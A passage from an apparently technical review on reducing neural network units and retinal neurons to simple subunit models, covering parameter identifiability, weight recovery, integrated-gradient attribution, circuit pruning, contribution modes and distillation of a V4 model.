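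Higher powers remove the ambiguity. Drives of 1 and 0 become 0.6 and 0.8 under the first rotation. The squares add up to 1 in both cases, but the fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.54. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, cite several proofs that a high enough power leaves only the order and scale of the units open, even in deep networks. (ReLU, for rectified linear unit, is the usual name for a unit that rectifies.)

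Rectified subunits can't rotate either, because each one leaves a kink in the response where its drive crosses zero. Their weak point is the identity

max(0, u) − max(0, −u) = u

A detector of dark-to-light edges is therefore equivalent to a detector of light-to-dark edges plus a linear term. If the reduced model includes a linear term, every subunit can change sign in this way. Even without one, the linear parts may cancel, as in an example from Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*. These two models are equal for every input:

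rect(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + rect(−x₁ − 1) + rect(−x₂ − 1) − 6

rect(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + rect(x₁ + 1) + rect(x₂ + 1) − 10

For x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, both models give −3, but only the first subunit is on in the first model, and only the other two are on in the second. An explanation of this response based on active subunits would therefore be completely different for the two models.

Ramakrishnan proved that this is the only ambiguity left in networks with one rectified layer, apart from obvious ones such as reordering subunits or merging duplicates. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) cites an earlier proof that such networks have no extra ambiguity unless two units switch on at the same boundary. The example above seems to be an exception, since its three boundaries are all different. Typical weights don't allow exact cancellation, though. The practical remedy is to leave out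 the linear term, or to keep it and fix the sign of each filter by a stated convention.

The remaining freedom depends on the nonlinearity. Much of this table follows the catalogue that Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) compiled in *Expand-and-Cluster*:

| Subunit nonlinearity | What the responses leave open, besides order |
|---|---|
| Square | Rotations among the filters |
| Cube or fourth power, filters linearly independent | Scale, and for the fourth power also sign |
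| Rectification | Scale, and sign if a linear term can compensate |
| Softplus (a smooth rectification) | Sign if a linear term can compensate |
| Tanh | A joint change of sign in the filter and its output weight |
| Exponential | Nothing, if subunits have no separate offset |

Adding layers creates further ambiguities. Grillo and Montúfar show that nearly every rectified architecture has a sizeable set of weight settings that the function determines up to the order and scale of the units. However, they also construct networks whose weights can vary continuously without changing the output, even though no unit can be removed. Attention, which language models use to combine information from different words, has a similar problem. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a method for recovering a single attention head from its outputs, but proves that when several heads are combined,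 their parameters are not unique in general.

### Local optima

Fitting is easy when the error surface is convex, meaning that the error halfway between two parameter settings is never larger than the average of their errors. Any downhill path then leads to the best fit. The error surface of a model with two rectified subunits is not convex. If the true filters are k₁ and k₂, the settings (k₁, k₂) and (k₂, k₁) both have zero error. Halfway between them, both filters equal (k₁ + k₂)/2, and the model reduces to an LN model. When the true filters' drives are 3 and −1, this model predicts 2 instead of 3, so its error is above zero.

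Humps like this matter in somewhat larger models, because some downhill paths there don't end at a perfect solution. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied models that sum rectified subunits, with Gaussian inputs and targets generated by a model of the same form. They proved that for 6 to 20 subunits there are local optima that are not the best fit. In their experiments, training often ended in one of these optima, and did so more often as the models grew. The proof involves neither noise nor a shortage of data, so more data can't fix the problem.

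Experiments on recovering a known network show the same pattern. Researchers build or train a "teacher" network, fit a "student" to its outputs, and compare the weights. Martinelli and colleagues took a teacher with four inputs and four hidden units and trained 20 students of the same size from different random starts. None reached zero error. They did recover the teacher from students with at least twice as many hidden units. The extra units give training many more ways to reach zero error, where every teacher unit has at least one copy in the student.

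Expand-and-Cluster exploits this in four steps:

1. Train several students that are wider than the teacher, typically four times as wide.
2. Pool their filters and group the similar ones.
3. Discard small or inconsistent groups, and merge each remaining group into one unit.
4. Train the resulting small network a little further.

The method relies on real units recurring across students while surplus units differ between students. It recovered 118 of 150 deliberately difficult teachers, and found exactly the right number of units in all but seven of those. The failures were mostly teachers with many units per input. On networks trained on real images, the results were good but less exact. For a rectified network with 64 hidden units trained on small colour photographs, the method returned nearly twice as many units as the teacher had.

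Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, avoid fitting. Their algorithm searches along straight lines through the input space for points where the slope of the output changes. These points lie on boundaries where a unit switches on or off. First-layer boundaries are flat and reveal the filters directly. The boundaries of later units bend where they cross earlier ones, and how much they bend gives the connecting weights. In a two-layer subunit model, the gradient changes by w × k across a subunit's boundary, so subtracting the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other gives the filter, but not its sign, because rect(u) and rect(−u) have the same kink.

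The algorithm recovered the first layer of small networks with two to four layers, and nearly all of the second layer in two-layer networks. Some weights can't be recovered because they have no effect on the output. For example, if a later unit is off whenever an earlier one is on, a small change to the weight between them doesn't change the output. The same can happen with a suppressive subunit if the modelled unit is always off when that subunit is active, which is another reason to fit the pre-activation.

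These recovery results all assume that the target is a network of the given form. A unit deep in an image classifier is not a sum of six rectified filters, so there is no exact answer to recover, and a search for kinks would find the kinks of a vast number of earlier units. The results are most useful for calibration. A researcher can build an artificial unit with known subunits, fit it using the same inputs and number of starts as for the real unit, and check whether the fit recovers the subunits. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust the fit to the real unit.

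Better starting points also help. Vintch and colleagues cut the stimuli into patches the size of the subunit filter and ran a covariance analysis on all the patches together. They used the direction with the largest variance as the first guess for the excitatory filter and the direction with the smallest variance for the suppressive filter. Liu and colleagues ran their factorization from 100 random starts. When comparing subunits between cells, they kept a subunit from the best run only if at least 50 of the runs had one in nearly the same place. This is a sensible check, but it does not prove that a subunit is real, because many starts can lead to the same poor solution.

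### Features that nearly always occur together

Suppose a unit responds with 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. In a set of 10,000 photographs, both features are present in 4,950, both are absent in 4,950, and only one is present in the other 100. A model that responds with 1 if either feature is present, or that averages the two, can make errors only on those 100 photographs, which are 1% of the set.

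The middle column below gives the explained variance of three wrong models on these photographs. For the last column, the researcher shows all four combinations of the features equally often.

| Wrong model | Photographs | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| First feature only | 0.98 | −0.33 |
| Either feature | 0.96 | −1.67 |

A negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the mean. On the photographs, even a model that ignores one of the features looks excellent.

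Reduced models are never exactly right. If one of the candidate rules were, a few of the 100 informative images would be enough to identify it from noise-free responses. But replacing "both" with "average" loses only 1% of the variance, so a least-squares fit will use the wrong rule whenever this lets the model gain more than 1% elsewhere. Collecting a million photographs doesn't change that trade-off.

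Features that almost never occur together cause the opposite problem. Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, fitted LN-LN models to ganglion cells of the salamander retina. The subunits had such high thresholds that usually only one drove the cell at a time. The researchers describe the computation as a logical OR, but when only one subunit is active, the responses would probably look the same for a sum or a maximum.

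Natural images can make it hard to identify the size of subunits, as well as their rule. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* describes a model without subunits, which combines the average brightness in a cell's receptive field with a measure of contrast. The stimulus was blurred before the contrast was computed, to find the scale below which the cells simply average brightness. The best blur for white noise was about 40 to 50 micrometres, but for natural movies the amount of blur made almost no difference, because they contain little fine detail. The contrast model also predicted responses at least as well as a subunit model derived from a covariance analysis, although a subunit model fitted with a better method might have outperformed it.

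The remedy is to change the inputs. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, tried to recover a network with 512 hidden units that had learned to classify handwritten digits. With the 60,000 training images as inputs, the fitted networks' error fell to about 0.0001, but their filters did not match the original's. On pictures of clothing, their error was about 5. Tripling the data with rotated or flipped digits, or with random noise that was as often positive as negative, still left some filters badly wrong. Adding two copies of each image, one with every pixel brightened by a random amount and one with every pixel darkened, recovered all 512 filters almost perfectly.

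The researchers attribute the difference to how much the hidden units' pre-activations vary across the inputs. When a unit sums 784 pixels, zero-mean noise largely cancels, but brightening or darkening the whole image does not. Extra inputs help only if they change the quantities the fit is meant to determine.

The researcher can also repeat the search for images on which two rival models disagree, refitting both models after each round. The search can drift towards strange images on which earlier layers behave abnormally, so it is better to start from natural images and limit how much the search changes them. If two features never differ within the range of inputs the model should cover, all the rules are equally correct over that range, and the report on the unit should leave the choice open.

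### How many subunits

Researchers usually choose the number of subunits by comparing predictions on held-out data, as with the clustering method. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did this separately for each cell. They also found it essential to penalize complicated filters, because the model otherwise overfitted its training data.

For recorded neurons, the best number of subunits by this criterion can't be read as the number of real inputs to the cell because, as Shah and colleagues point out, it also depends on how fine the stimulus is and how many spikes were recorded. One or two subunits were best for 48% of their ON parasol cells and 3% of their OFF parasol cells. The ON cells gained much less from extra subunits, so part of the difference may be because weak nonlinearity is harder to detect.

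Surplus subunits can be easy to recognise when the model family is right. When Yan, Yu and colleagues fitted a simulated cell in *Revealing structure components of the retina by deep learning networks* (2017), the surplus filters stayed random and close to zero. Surplus units are harder to recognise in the wide student networks of Expand-and-Cluster. Two units may have the same filter and opposite output weights, so that they cancel, or a unit may have its boundary outside the range of the inputs, so that it contributes only a constant or a linear term. It is worth merging or deleting such units before counting subunits.

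Held-out data don't clearly show when to stop adding subunits to a model of a typical network unit, because there is no noise to overfit and, with enough data, the score can keep rising slowly as the model grows. Grillo and Montúfar prove that, for a sizeable set of weights in most architectures, no shallower network with typical weights computes exactly the same function, however wide it is. A two-layer model of a deep unit is therefore usually an approximation, and the number of subunits depends on how much detail the modeller wants to keep. Reporting the accuracy for each number of subunits is more honest than claiming that the unit has a specific number of them.

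### The wrong family of nonlinearity

A flexible model can imitate an operation it lacks by using extra subunits. Suppose a unit squares one drive s, for values between −1 and 1, and the researcher fits it with rectified subunits. The sum of these subunits is made of straight pieces, so it can only approximate the curve. If n pieces of equal width join points on the true curve, the largest error is 1/n², or about 0.06 for four pieces and 0.016 for eight. Adding subunits always reduces the error, but they all have the same filter (or its negative) and differ only in their thresholds, which is a sign that the model lacks the right operation. The researcher can fix this by replacing the group with one subunit whose nonlinearity has an adjustable shape.

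A missing normalization is harder to recognise. Let the true response be s₁/(1 + s₂), where neither drive is negative. Raising s₂ from 0 to 1 halves the response, from 2 to 1 if s₁ is 2 and from 8 to 4 if s₁ is 8. A suppressive subunit that subtracts s₂ is right in the first case, but gives 7 in the second. Adding a third subunit repairs this:

s₁ − s₂ − 0.5 × rect(s₁ + 6s₂ − 8)

This model fits all four values exactly. A reader would conclude that the unit contains a detector for the combination of the two features, although it has no such part. The model also fails outside the fitted range. For drives of 8 and 3, the unit's true response is 2, but the model gives −4.

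The researcher can test for division by strengthening the preferred feature while keeping the suppressive one constant. If the amount of suppression grows in proportion, a model with a normalization stage should need fewer parts to do as well as the subtractive one. The inputs need to cover a wide range of contrast, because subtraction and division have nearly the same effect over a narrow range.

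Some mismatches produce a very distinctive symptom. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found that training often drives two units towards the same filter while their output weights grow without limit, one positive and one negative. Take two softplus subunits with weights of 50 and −50:

50 × softplus(u + 0.01v) − 50 × softplus(u − 0.01v) ≈ v × sigmoid(u)

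The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1, so the pair acts as a gate that lets v through when u is large, and neither subunit can be interpreted alone. These solutions are hard to spot from the error because they fit about as well as ordinary ones, and training slows so much that it appears to have finished. In one example with infinite data, Martinelli and colleagues found that the best fit lies at infinitely large weights, so no finite setting is optimal. They suggest that many such pairs may indicate an unsuitable architecture. For a reduced model, the natural response is to replace each pair with an explicit gate or multiplication and refit. A penalty on large weights would make the problem harder to see without fixing the mismatch.

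### Units that almost never respond

If a unit responds to one image in 1,000, it will respond to about 50 photographs in a set of 50,000. Fifty examples can't determine several filters with hundreds of weights each. The 49,950 zeros only put an upper limit on the pre-activation, and a model that always predicts zero is right 99.9% of the time. Recorded neurons have the same problem. The V1 cells that Vintch and colleagues fitted worst were those that responded only weakly to the stimulus.

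Fitting a network unit's pre-activation uses every image, but the fit will mostly describe how strongly different images suppress the unit. The researcher should therefore add inputs near and above the threshold, either by searching a larger collection or by adjusting images that nearly activate the unit.

Adding only images that produce strong responses changes the balance of the data, and an approximate model will shift to fit those images. Weighting can correct this. If the researcher keeps all 50 images that activate the unit and a random 950 of the others, each of the 950 should count about 53 times as much as an activating image to represent the original set. Equal weights give a better model of the unit when it is active. Both choices are reasonable, but they can produce different subunits.

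## Extracting a reduced model from the network's own parts

A network unit already has filters in the layers below it, and a researcher can read them from the weights. Instead of fitting new filters to the unit's responses alone, the researcher can find which existing filters matter to the unit and drop the rest. This avoids rotated filters and poor random starts, but it limits the reduced model to filters the network has.

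Tanaka and colleagues extracted a reduced model from the parts of their network model of the salamander retina. The network takes a film clip of 50 by 50 pixels and 40 time steps. Its first layer has eight channels, and each applies one filter at 36 by 36 positions, for a total of 10,368 units. A second layer of eight channels and a final weighted sum turn their outputs into the firing rate of a ganglion cell, with rectification after every stage. The network had learned only from natural scenes, but it also reproduced several well-known responses to flashes and moving bars. The researchers wanted to know how it produced them.

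### Splitting a response into contributions

Their first step uses integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for attribution, which means calculating how much each input or earlier unit contributed to a response. Suppose the clip x fades in from a blank screen, so that the network receives αx while α rises from 0 to 1. The pre-activation zᵢ of first-layer unit i then changes steadily, by a total of sᵢ = kᵢ · x, the unit's drive. Meanwhile, the gradient ∂r/∂zᵢ shows how strongly a change in that unit would affect the response r at each stage of the fade. The contribution of unit i is

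Aᵢ = sᵢ × Gᵢ, where Gᵢ is the average of ∂r/∂zᵢ as α goes from 0 to 1

G is called the effective weight. By the chain rule, the response grows at a rate of s₁ ∂r/∂z₁ + s₂ ∂r/∂z₂ + … as α rises. Adding up this growth from 0 to 1 gives

r(x) − r(0) = A₁ + A₂ + …

Tanaka's group assumed that a blank screen gives no response, so the contributions add up to the response exactly.

For example, a later unit might add two drives and rectify the sum above a threshold of 1, so that r = rect(s₁ + s₂ − 1). Drives of 3 and −1 give a response of 1. During the fade, the sum inside the brackets is 2α − 1, which is positive only for the second half. The gradient for each drive is therefore 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, which averages to an effective weight of 0.5. The drives contribute 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the response of 1.

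Simpler methods give the wrong total here. The gradient at the blank screen is zero, so a linear approximation around it predicts no response. Multiplying each drive by the gradient at the full stimulus gives 3 and −1, which add up to 2.

If the contrast doubles, the drives become 6 and −2, and the unit is on for the last three quarters of the fade. The effective weights rise to 0.75, and the contributions become 4.5 and −1.5. The effective weights change even though the network's connections stay the same, because they include the effect of every nonlinearity between the first layer and the response.

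### From 10,368 contributions to three channels

The second step uses the symmetry of the stimulus. A full-field flash is the same everywhere, so all 1,296 units of a channel have the same drive. Their contributions differ only in their effective weights, which the researcher can add up:

contribution of channel c = (drive of channel c) × (sum of its effective weights over all positions)

This leaves eight contributions, one per channel. A moving bar is uniform along its length but not across it, so summing along its length leaves 8 × 36 = 288 contributions. Neither reduction loses any accuracy, because each only groups equal drives.

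The third step introduces the approximation by keeping only the channels with large contributions. The resulting model has one hidden layer, in which each remaining channel filters the stimulus and feeds the ganglion cell through its effective weight. Tanaka and colleagues kept the smallest set of channels that reproduced the defining features of each response.

They analysed four responses. In the table, an ON channel raises the cell's response when the light increases, and an OFF channel raises it when the light decreases.

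| Response | What the ganglion cell does | Channels kept | How the channels produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted stimulus | Fires a burst when a regular series of flashes stops | OFF channel 3, ON channels 2 and 6 | The two ON channels have different delays and together set the time of the peak |
| Latency coding | Responds sooner when the change in contrast is larger | OFF channel 3, ON channel 2 | The slower ON channel cuts short the fast OFF response |
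| Motion reversal | Fires a burst at a fixed delay after a moving bar turns back | Channels 2 and 3 | Channel 3 causes the burst, and channel 2 cuts off its late part |
| Motion anticipation | Responds ahead of where the delay in the retina would put a moving bar | Channels 2 and 3 | Channel 2 suppresses the response behind the bar's leading edge |

The omitted-stimulus response was the least understood. For flash rates of 6 to 12 per second, the delay between the last flash and the peak of the burst grows in proportion to the interval between flashes. One earlier theory required bipolar cells to adjust their oscillations to the flash rate, but recordings had found no such adjustment. Another theory, which combined one ON and one OFF pathway, could reproduce the shift in the start of the burst but not in its peak.

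In the reduced model, the OFF channel accounts for the small responses to individual flashes, and the two ON channels account for the burst. Channel 2 has a filter that peaks early and has a long tail, so it adds up several recent flashes. It contributes strongly when flashes come quickly, but less when they come slowly, because fewer of them fall within the tail. Channel 6 has a filter that peaks later and responds only to the last flash, so its contribution is the same at every rate. As the flashes slow, the burst peaks later because the timing of its peak depends more on channel 6.

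Motion reversal shows why the effective weights are useful. An LN model reproduces the first response to the bar but not the burst after the bar reverses. Channel 3 then has positive drives at some positions and negative drives at others, so any sum with fixed weights largely cancels. In the network, the effective weights rapidly change sign. For example, drives of 2 and −2 sum to 0 with weights of 1 and 1, but to 4 with weights of 1 and −1.

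For latency coding, motion reversal and motion anticipation, the reductions agreed with mechanisms that earlier experiments had suggested. This agreement is good evidence that the method can find the relevant parts of a network, and that this network resembles the retina in some respects. The same two channels appear in all four reductions, although Tanaka and colleagues analysed each response separately.

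A negative contribution is easy to misread as inhibition. Suppose a first-layer unit has a bias of 1 and excites the ganglion cell. A drive of −3 switches the unit off, and its output falls from 1 to 0. The unit is on for the first third of the fade, so its effective weight is 1/3 and its contribution is −1. The stimulus has only removed excitation that was present with a blank screen. Researchers need to check the sign of the effective weight as well as the contribution to distinguish lost excitation from inhibition.

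### A test in the mouse retina

The account of the omitted-stimulus response was a new hypothesis about the retina, and a later experiment counts against it. Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, recorded ganglion cells in mice while showing series of 12 dark flashes at 6 to 16 per second. In cells with the predictive response, the delay of the burst after the flashes stopped increased by about as much as the interval between flashes (a slope of 1.13). When the researchers blocked signals from glycinergic amacrine cells, a class of inhibitory cells, the burst remained, but its delay hardly depended on the interval (a slope of 0.07).

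Ebert's group explain this with an inhibitory synapse that weakens with repeated use. Faster flashes weaken it more, so less inhibition delays the burst and the peak comes sooner. In their circuit model, holding the strength of this synapse constant reduced the slope from 1.13 to 0.31. They conclude that a mechanism with only excitatory ON inputs does not match their results, and suspect that the channels in the salamander network mix the properties of bipolar and amacrine cells.

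The evidence isn't decisive, because salamanders may use a different mechanism from mice and the drug affects the whole retina. Ebert and colleagues also had no way to stop the synapse from weakening without changing its strength, so that part of their explanation rests on the model. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a 2025 review of amacrine cells, accepts that glycinergic cells are critical but notes that the specific cells remain unidentified.

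The network has no synapses that weaken with use, so no reduced model of it could have revealed them. The reduced model may still describe the network correctly.

### Special stimuli, changing weights and deeper networks

The reduced model's main weakness is that its effective weights depend on the stimulus. To get the weights for a new stimulus, the researcher has to run the full network, so the reduced model can't make predictions by itself unless the weights stay roughly constant. The model of the omitted-stimulus response did hold across the range of flash rates that produce the response.

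Exact contributions also don't determine how a unit combines its drives. If a unit multiplies two drives of 3 and 1, the method splits the response of 3 into 1.5 and 1.5. A unit that adds the same drives with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 has the same contributions. The two units' responses differ only when the drives change, so one stimulus can't distinguish between them.

A reviewer of the paper by Tanaka and colleagues objected that the number of channels in the reduced model looked arbitrary, because the model left out channel 1, which also seemed important for the omitted-stimulus response. The reviewer also asked whether a network built with two or three channels from the start could have produced all the results. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) partly answered this in a later paper from the same group, *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*. They tried different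 numbers of channels and chose eight, the smallest number that gave nearly the best predictions. Three channels may therefore be enough for four laboratory stimuli but not for natural scenes.

The 2023 paper also shows that training the network again from different random starts produced very similar units. If the units had changed with every random start, an explanation in terms of channels 2 and 3 would describe only one training run. Anyone reducing a unit in another network can run the same check, provided they can train the network more than once. Many of the units also resembled interneurons (the cells between the eye's light detectors and its ganglion cells) that the researchers had recorded in other retinas and had not used for training. The best matches between units and recorded cells were about as close as the best matches between recorded cells.

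The reduction from 10,368 contributions to eight relies on symmetry that most natural stimuli lack, so it can't be used for photographs. Tanaka and colleagues suggested applying principal component analysis to the units' activity instead. The model is also limited by having a single hidden layer, because its effective weights hide what the second layer does. In a deep classifier, they would hide nearly all of the computation.

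Their supplement proposes a way to address both problems. A short natural film produces only a limited variety of spatial patterns in each channel, so suppose that K patterns are enough to describe them. Starting at the last layer, the researcher uses integrated gradients to attribute the response to the K patterns in each channel of the layer before. The researcher then drops the unimportant channels and repeats the process for each remaining channel, one layer further back, until reaching the pixels. The amount of computation grows with the number of layers times K times the number of channels per layer. For 10 layers, 5 patterns and 500 channels, this product is on the order of 25,000, while the number of separate paths through the network is vastly larger.

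The proposal seems sensible, but it came without a demonstration, and later work from the group has gone in another direction. It also relies on K being small. A few seconds of film may need five patterns per channel, but thousands of unrelated photographs would need many more.

### Pruning a classifier to one circuit

Pruning reduces a deep network more directly, by deleting the connections a unit does not need and leaving the rest unchanged. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* gives a simple example. Some ganglion cells prefer light in one image and dark in another, and a network model reproduced this switch by pooling ON and OFF filters. When the researchers removed the ON filters from the trained model, the switch disappeared.

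Hamblin and colleagues made this systematic for image classifiers. They look for the subnetwork that changes the filter's responses least, while using at most κ of the original weights:

minimize the sum over images of |f(original weights) − f(pruned weights)|

Every weight must either keep its original value or become zero. Ordinary pruning usually retrains the network after each round of deletions, but here retraining could create a circuit that the original network did not contain.

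Trying every subset is impossible, so they score each kernel separately and keep those with the highest scores. Their preferred score, which they call ActGrad, multiplies each value a in the kernel's output by the gradient of the filter's response f:

score = average over positions of |a × ∂f/∂a|

The product estimates how much f would change if a became zero, assuming f is roughly linear over that range. The size of a kernel's weights is a poor substitute because it ignores how later layers scale the kernel's output. A kernel with an output of 10 scores only 0.1 if the later layers multiply it by 0.01, whereas a kernel with an output of 1 scores 2 if they multiply it by 2.

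The researchers tested this on 60 filters in each of several classifiers, with 2,000 images. ActGrad and two related scores gave similar results, and all three preserved responses better than a score based on weight size. For one of the two related scores, the researchers recalculated the values ten times as they removed kernels, because removing some kernels can change the importance of others, but this made little difference.

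They then pruned all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet, and did the same in a version they had trained further to push unneeded kernels towards zero. In this sparser version, every filter's responses still had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals after half of the relevant kernels were removed. With a fifth or fewer of the kernels left, the results varied widely between filters. When only 0.1% remained, 81% of the circuits had no unbroken path from the image to the filter, although a few filters still kept most of their response pattern. The 13-kernel circuit described earlier is therefore an extreme case.

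The correlations may also slightly overstate how well the circuits match the original responses. Hamblin and colleagues used the absolute value of the correlation, so a circuit whose output is always a tenth of the original response gets a perfect score, as does one whose output has the wrong sign. Anyone using the circuit as a reduced model should rescale its output and also report R².

The method can also isolate the parts behind a single response. One AlexNet filter appears to detect concentric circles, and the researchers showed it quarter-circle arcs of different sizes at different angles. They picked one arc that produced a strong response and pruned the network to preserve only that response. The remaining circuit still responded to arcs of every size at that angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. A second circuit, pruned for an arc at a different angle, behaved in the same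 way, and the two circuits had very few kernels in common. This filter therefore seems to use largely separate parts for different angles and the same parts for different sizes. (It also responds negatively to corners, so the circuits contain inhibition as well.)

### Keeping excitation and inhibition in balance

The ActGrad score ignores whether a connection excites or inhibits, which can distort a heavily pruned circuit. Suppose a unit receives four inputs of 3 and ten inputs of −1, for a total of 2. Keeping the seven inputs largest in magnitude leaves all four positive ones and three negative ones, for a total of 9. Keeping half of each kind leaves two positive and five negative inputs, for a total of 1, much closer to the original 2.

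Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, prune positive and negative connections separately for this reason. They also decide how much to prune each layer by measuring how much the result would suffer if they pruned that layer further. They extracted 1,000 circuits from AlexNet, one for each of its categories. The circuits needed 6% of the original network and were 2% more accurate than the full network.

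The circuits overlap most in the layers closest to the input image. On average, they kept about 93% of the weights in the first layer but 5.2% in the sixth, where the median connection belonged to three of the 1,000 circuits. This fits the general view that classifiers use shared edge and colour detectors in early layers and more specialised features in later ones. Many connections in the later layers were used almost exclusively for either animals or inanimate things.

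AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so if the six percent figure refers to weights, each circuit still has more than three million, too many to draw as a diagram. The circuits classify more accurately than the full network, so they can't be giving the same responses. Presumably some of the removed connections caused errors. A circuit may be a good model of how to recognise its category, but it is a less exact model of what the category's unit does, because it doesn't reproduce all of the unit's mistakes.

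The problem can be worse when a training procedure chooses which connections to keep. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruning in a vision transformer, cites evidence that circuits found this way can follow rules the full model does not use, or generalize differently. Scoring connections one at a time reduces this risk because nothing is optimized to make the circuit perform well. But deleting most of a network still puts the remaining units in conditions that did not occur in training.

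### Grouping contributions into modes

In 2026, Melander and colleagues, including two members of the original retina project, applied integrated gradients again, this time to much deeper networks. They used their method, CODEC (contribution decomposition), to look for groups of channels that act together.

There are two ways to apply integrated gradients to a hidden layer. The researcher can fade in the layer's activity in a straight line from its baseline to its final value, or fade in the image and let the hidden activity change as it will, as in the retinal study. In that case the contribution of hidden unit j to an output y is

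Cⱼ = sum over small steps in α of (∂y/∂hⱼ) × (change in hⱼ)

In both versions, the contributions add up to the change in the output, but they can be divided differently among the units. Suppose y = h₁ × h₂, and fading in the image makes h₁ grow as α and h₂ as α², so that both units and y end at 1. Following a straight line in the hidden layer gives each unit half of the change in y. Fading in the image gives h₁ a third and h₂ two thirds, because h₂ grows mostly late, when h₁ is already large. An exact contribution can therefore still depend on the choice of path. CODEC fades in the image because this also lets the researcher trace each hidden unit's contribution back to individual pixels.

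For ResNet-50, Melander's group computed the contribution of every channel to the score of the network's top category, for 50,000 images and using ten steps per image. This took about four hours on one graphics processor. They added up the contributions over all positions in a channel, which gives one number per channel and image. A sparse autoencoder then approximated the list of contributions c for each image as

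c ≈ D × z

Each column of D is a mode, a fixed pattern of contributions across channels, and z gives the strength of each mode for that image. The method allows only positive values in D and sets weak values of z to zero, so each image uses few modes. For instance, if three channels contribute (3, 3, 0) to one image and (5, 5, 0) to another, a single mode of (1, 1, 0) with strengths of 3 and 5 describes both.

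The modes accounted for 85% of the variance in the contributions, and the same procedure accounted for 84% of the variance in the channels' activity, so contributions are not noticeably easier to compress. For each category, the researchers then found the mode that tracked it best and either removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode or kept only those. For the category "black widow", removing 2% of channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other categories mostly unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 categories, these interventions showed that modes based on contributions picked out the necessary channels more reliably than modes based on activity.

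This result makes sense because a channel can be very active without affecting the decision, or while counting against it. In the early layers of ResNet-50, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones at other positions. In later layers, the two became nearly independent. The modes describe only the positive contributions, so they leave out whatever lowers a category's score.

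The method worked less well on a vision transformer. Modes based on contributions were still better than modes based on activity, but removing their channels had a weaker effect than in ResNet-50. One reason is that a transformer's layers add to a running total instead of replacing it. Removing an entire feed-forward layer from one block reduced performance by only about 10%, so removing any group of channels within it could not reduce performance much more.

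The researchers also applied CODEC to networks that predict the responses of populations of 4 to 17 salamander ganglion cells. The output they analysed was a measure of how unusual the population's response was at each moment. When a single mode was active, it tended to produce similar receptive fields in different cells. When several modes were active at once, a cell's receptive field changed with the combination, ranging from the classic centre with an opposing surround to stripes and textures. A description with one fixed filter per cell would average over these changes.

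Melander and colleagues designed CODEC to explain a network's outputs, but its formulas work for any single number. A researcher could use the pre-activation of one hidden unit as the target, and the modes would show which groups of earlier channels drive that unit.

### How these reductions compare with a subunit model

Extraction and fitting have roughly opposite strengths:

| Reduction | What the parts are | Can it run without the full model? | What remains hard to explain |
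|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka and colleagues | A few first-layer channels with effective weights | Only if the effective weights stay constant | Why the effective weights change |
| Pruned circuit | The network's own kernels and rectified units | Yes | What each of many parts does |
| CODEC | Groups of channels that act together | No | How each channel computes its response |
| Fitted subunit model | New filters with standard nonlinearities | Yes | Whether the network computes the response this way |

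Because the parts of an extracted model exist in the network, researchers can test them there. If a pruned circuit contains a filter for vertical edges, for example, they can switch that filter off in the full model and see whether the unit's response changes as expected. A filter from a fitted model may have no counterpart in the network to switch off.

On the other hand, the network's parts may be poorly suited to describing what the unit does. For example, a network whose only nonlinearity is rectification might use eight units to approximate each of the two squares in an energy model. A perfect extraction would then return 16 parts, while a subunit model with squaring needs only two. The parts may also be polysemantic, so a circuit diagram can show that a unit depends on an earlier channel even when no one can say what that channel represents.

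Measuring how much each subunit contributes to a unit's response can help turn extracted parts into a subunit model. If the response is a sum of subunits, w₁f(s₁) + w₂f(s₂) + …, with f(0) = 0, then integrated gradients give each subunit a contribution of exactly wᵢf(sᵢ). Plotting a subunit's contribution against its drive sᵢ for many images then shows its nonlinearity. A parabola indicates squaring, and a line that is flat on one side indicates rectification. If the points scatter widely instead of following one curve, the subunits interact, and the model needs an output nonlinearity, normalization or something similar.

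A practical way to combine the two routes is to extract the few channels that matter most, use their filters as the starting subunits, and fit only the nonlinearities and weights. The resulting model can run on its own and keeps a clear link to the network. This should work best when the important channels are close to the pixels, as in the retinal network. For a unit deep in a classifier, each extracted channel would need its own reduced model.

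## Compressing a large model into a small one by distillation and pruning

In distillation, a researcher runs the full model on a very large set of inputs and trains a small network to reproduce its responses, then prunes the filters the small network doesn't need. The small network learns its own filters, so it may arrive at the same response by a different computation. Extraction instead keeps some of the full model's own parts. Hamblin's group ruled out retraining because they wanted a circuit that the original network already contained.

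### Shrinking a model of V4

Cowley and colleagues used distillation and pruning to compress their 60-million-parameter model of V4 into models with about 12,000 parameters each. *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of this work, describes the procedure in detail.

The large model, or teacher, begins with a pretrained ResNet-50. The researchers froze it, cut it off at a middle layer, and fed that layer's 1,024 channels into 25 smaller convolutional networks. The teacher's prediction is the average of the 25 outputs. Each of these networks overfits the recordings in its own way, so averaging cancels part of the error. The training data came from three monkeys and about 78,000 different images.

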